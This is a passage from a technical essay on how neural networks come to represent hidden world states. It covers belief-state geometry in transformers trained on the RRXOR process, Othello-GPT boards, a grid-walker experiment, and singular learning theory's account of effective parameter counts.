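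The falling error is good evidence that training improved the encoding. But the Mess3 result is a weak test of whether the network represents more than its next-token predictions, because distances between those predictions closely match distances between beliefs. A kernel machine that predicted Mess3 well would have much the same pattern in its outputs.

The second process, RRXOR, is a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, and repeats. No pair of tokens is correlated, so pairwise statistics would predict no structure. An observer can have 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's encoded beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.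 The network had evidently kept information it didn't need to predict the next token.

No single layer contained the whole RRXOR pattern. The researchers found it only when they combined the activations of all layers. Combining layers also gives a probe more random features to use, so a random network of similar size would be an especially useful control.

The theory is also less secure for transformers than for recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and carry all their memory in a single hidden state. A recurrent network can't recover any part of its belief that it discards, whereas a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens again, so it could in principle recompute whatever it needs for each prediction. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without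 encoding the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't determine the form of the representation, and something about training must favour the linear one.

According to the literature review in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), Piotrowski and co-authors (2025) proposed and tested a mechanism for belief updating in self-attention. Riechers and co-authors (2025) extended the analysis to recurrent networks and a broader class of generating processes.

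### From beliefs to an Othello board

Every move in Othello is visible, so an ideal observer always knows the position. Shai and colleagues point out that each position determines the probabilities of all future moves, so belief states in such games correspond to board states. This is the most direct explanation any of these theories offers for Othello-GPT. It also fits Karvonen's finding that a chess model encodes the players' skill, since skill is a hidden property that affects future moves.

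The form of Othello-GPT's representation is harder to derive. A belief assigns a probability to every possible position, and 64 tiles with three states each have about 3.4 × 10³⁰ combinations. Most can't arise in play, but those that can are still far too many for a layer with 512 activations. Shai and colleagues expect a network to compress such beliefs. Linear probes read the board tile by tile, and describing it that way takes only 128 numbers. A 2026 follow-up by Shai and co-authors reports that transformers learn factored representations. This suggests how a belief about whole positions could be represented tile by tile, although factoring suits a belief only if its parts are sufficiently independent.

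The theory also doesn't explain the choice between "mine"/"yours" labels and black/white labels. Given whose turn it is, the two sets contain the same information. The "mine"/"yours" labels make legal moves easier to find, but that advantage depends on what the later layers can compute, not on what an ideal observer must know.

The theory also leaves open whether feature learning is necessary, because it specifies what information a good predictor must have but not how training produces one. A kernel's spectrum could help explain the role of training by showing which parts of the belief are easy to learn from a given number of games, but it would not show whether a middle layer would come to encode them.

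The argument also assumes that the model predicts nearly optimally, which success at a task doesn't guarantee. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three systems that learn to predict how their internal state will change after each action. On simple control problems, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even when their predicted states soon diverged from the states they inferred from actual observations. These systems train partly on reward and choose actions, so the result is weak evidence about next-token prediction in Othello.

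Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's method does expose a gap in the probing evidence, though. When they added noise to a simulator's transitions but left its encoding of the current state intact, probes still recovered that state perfectly while predictions of later states failed. Similarly, a probe that reads an Othello board after each move doesn't test whether the network could update the board correctly by itself.

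### A walker on a grid

The grid-walker study separates the information needed to predict the next move from the information needed to predict the whole future, in a world where both have exact formulas. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, following a path chosen uniformly from all those that finish at a required endpoint. The model sees up to eight moves as tokens and never receives the walker's coordinates.

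If the walker must return to the start, it becomes more likely to head back as its steps run out. After five moves to the right, it has 15 steps left and is five squares from the start. The next move is left with probability 4/9, up or down with probability 2/9 each, and right with probability 1/9. The probabilities of all future paths depend only on the position (x, y) and the number of steps taken, t.

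In a second version, the walker has two possible endpoints. In a third, obstacles allow only upward or downward moves from three different positions. Those positions have identical next-step probabilities but different longer futures, so this version is a spatial counterpart of RRXOR.

The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers, and all three versions reached the best possible loss. Immediately after the first attention step, a linear function of x/t, y/t and log t explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the activations, including for the version with obstacles.

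The attention step gives roughly equal weight to all earlier moves. Each move contributes a vector, with left opposite right and up opposite down, so averaging the vectors gives the walker's average displacement per move. Attention also averages contributions that depend only on a move's place in the sequence, and this average indicates the time step.

The representation was also nearly the same for different versions of the task. On a similarity score where 1 means that two sets of activations are identical except for rotation and scale, well-trained networks for different versions scored 0.95 to 0.97 at this stage. The next step, which processes each position separately, adapted the shared coordinates to each version's next-move probabilities. After this step, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.43 between a network for the simplest version and a one-layer network for the version with obstacles.

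A probe might recover the position even from an untrained transformer. If attention is nearly uniform, the transformer averages four random vectors, one for each move, weighted by how often that move occurred, and the displacement is a linear function of those frequencies. Successful decoding would therefore be weak evidence of feature learning.

Fitting the activations from the three features is a stricter test, because random move vectors would also encode the proportion of moves that were horizontal, which none of the three features contains. In the trained network, opposite moves have opposite vectors, so this information cancels out. Training seems to have removed it as well as making the position easier to read.

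Recurrent networks reached the same loss, and linear probes could recover the same coordinates from their activations. But the coordinates explained much less of those activations, and there was no separate stage devoted to the coordinates. Networks that predict equally well can therefore represent the same world differently, so a theory of which representation forms has to include the architecture as well as the data.

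The example is much simpler than Othello. The walker's position is a sum of its moves, so a fixed kernel could learn it easily. Averaging also discards the order of the moves, which doesn't affect the walker's position but would matter in Othello. But the study shows that a transformer can learn a coordinate system for a world it is never shown directly, even when the next prediction doesn't require one.

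### Singular learning theory

In 2023, Furman's preferred alternative was singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory whose main ideas predate modern deep learning. It measures a model's complexity by how quickly the volume of parameter settings with excess loss below ε shrinks as ε gets smaller. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient (not an eigenvalue) and 2λ acts as the effective number of parameters.

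For example, the network f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) has three parameters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean zero and variance one. If the target is x₁, the parameters must satisfy two conditions, vu₁ = 1 and vu₂ = 0. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume of good settings by about the same factor, so λ = 1 and the network has two effective parameters. If the target is zero everywhere, v = 0 is enough. The volume then shrinks by a factor of only about 10, so λ = ½ and the network has one effective parameter.

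Furman's point was that a network can in this way adjust its complexity to its training data, which makes it less surprising that very large networks generalize. With N examples, a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low value of

N × (average loss) + λ ln N

Suppose a set of crude Othello rules had an average loss of 0.301 and λ = 100, while a solution that computed the exact board had a loss of 0.300 and λ = 1,000. The theory would predict the crude rules when there is little data and the exact board after about 15 million examples. Its supporters hope to explain sudden changes of this kind, among other things.

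This selection mechanism needs a model that is nonlinear in its parameters. In the kernel regime, the output is linear in the parameters, so with squared error and a given distribution of inputs, the loss has the same curvature, and therefore the same λ, for every target the model can fit exactly. A kernel's spectrum still predicts that some targets need fewer examples than others, but a simple target doesn't reduce the effective number of parameters as it does in the three-parameter network.

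Furman supported the theory by citing its quantitative account of sudden transitions in toy models of superposition. He also thought grokking and circuits fitted it intuitively, but acknowledged that nobody had shown this rigorously. When another participant objected that most theories of deep learning could explain the basic facts about large networks, Furman agreed that those facts alone weren't much evidence. He said the framework strongly suggested a connection to real-world structure, but that nobody had fully developed it.

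For Othello, the theory would favour an internal board if computing one took fewer effective parameters than finding each legal move separately. This is plausible because the rules for all 60 moves can reuse the same 64 tiles. Testing it would require estimating λ for both kinds of solution, and on the partial-rules reading of Othello-GPT, the trained network may be a mixture of the two. λ also doesn't identify what the hidden layers encode, and gradient descent may not find the solution that a Bayesian learner would prefer. No published work appears to have used the theory to predict the board representation in Othello-GPT.
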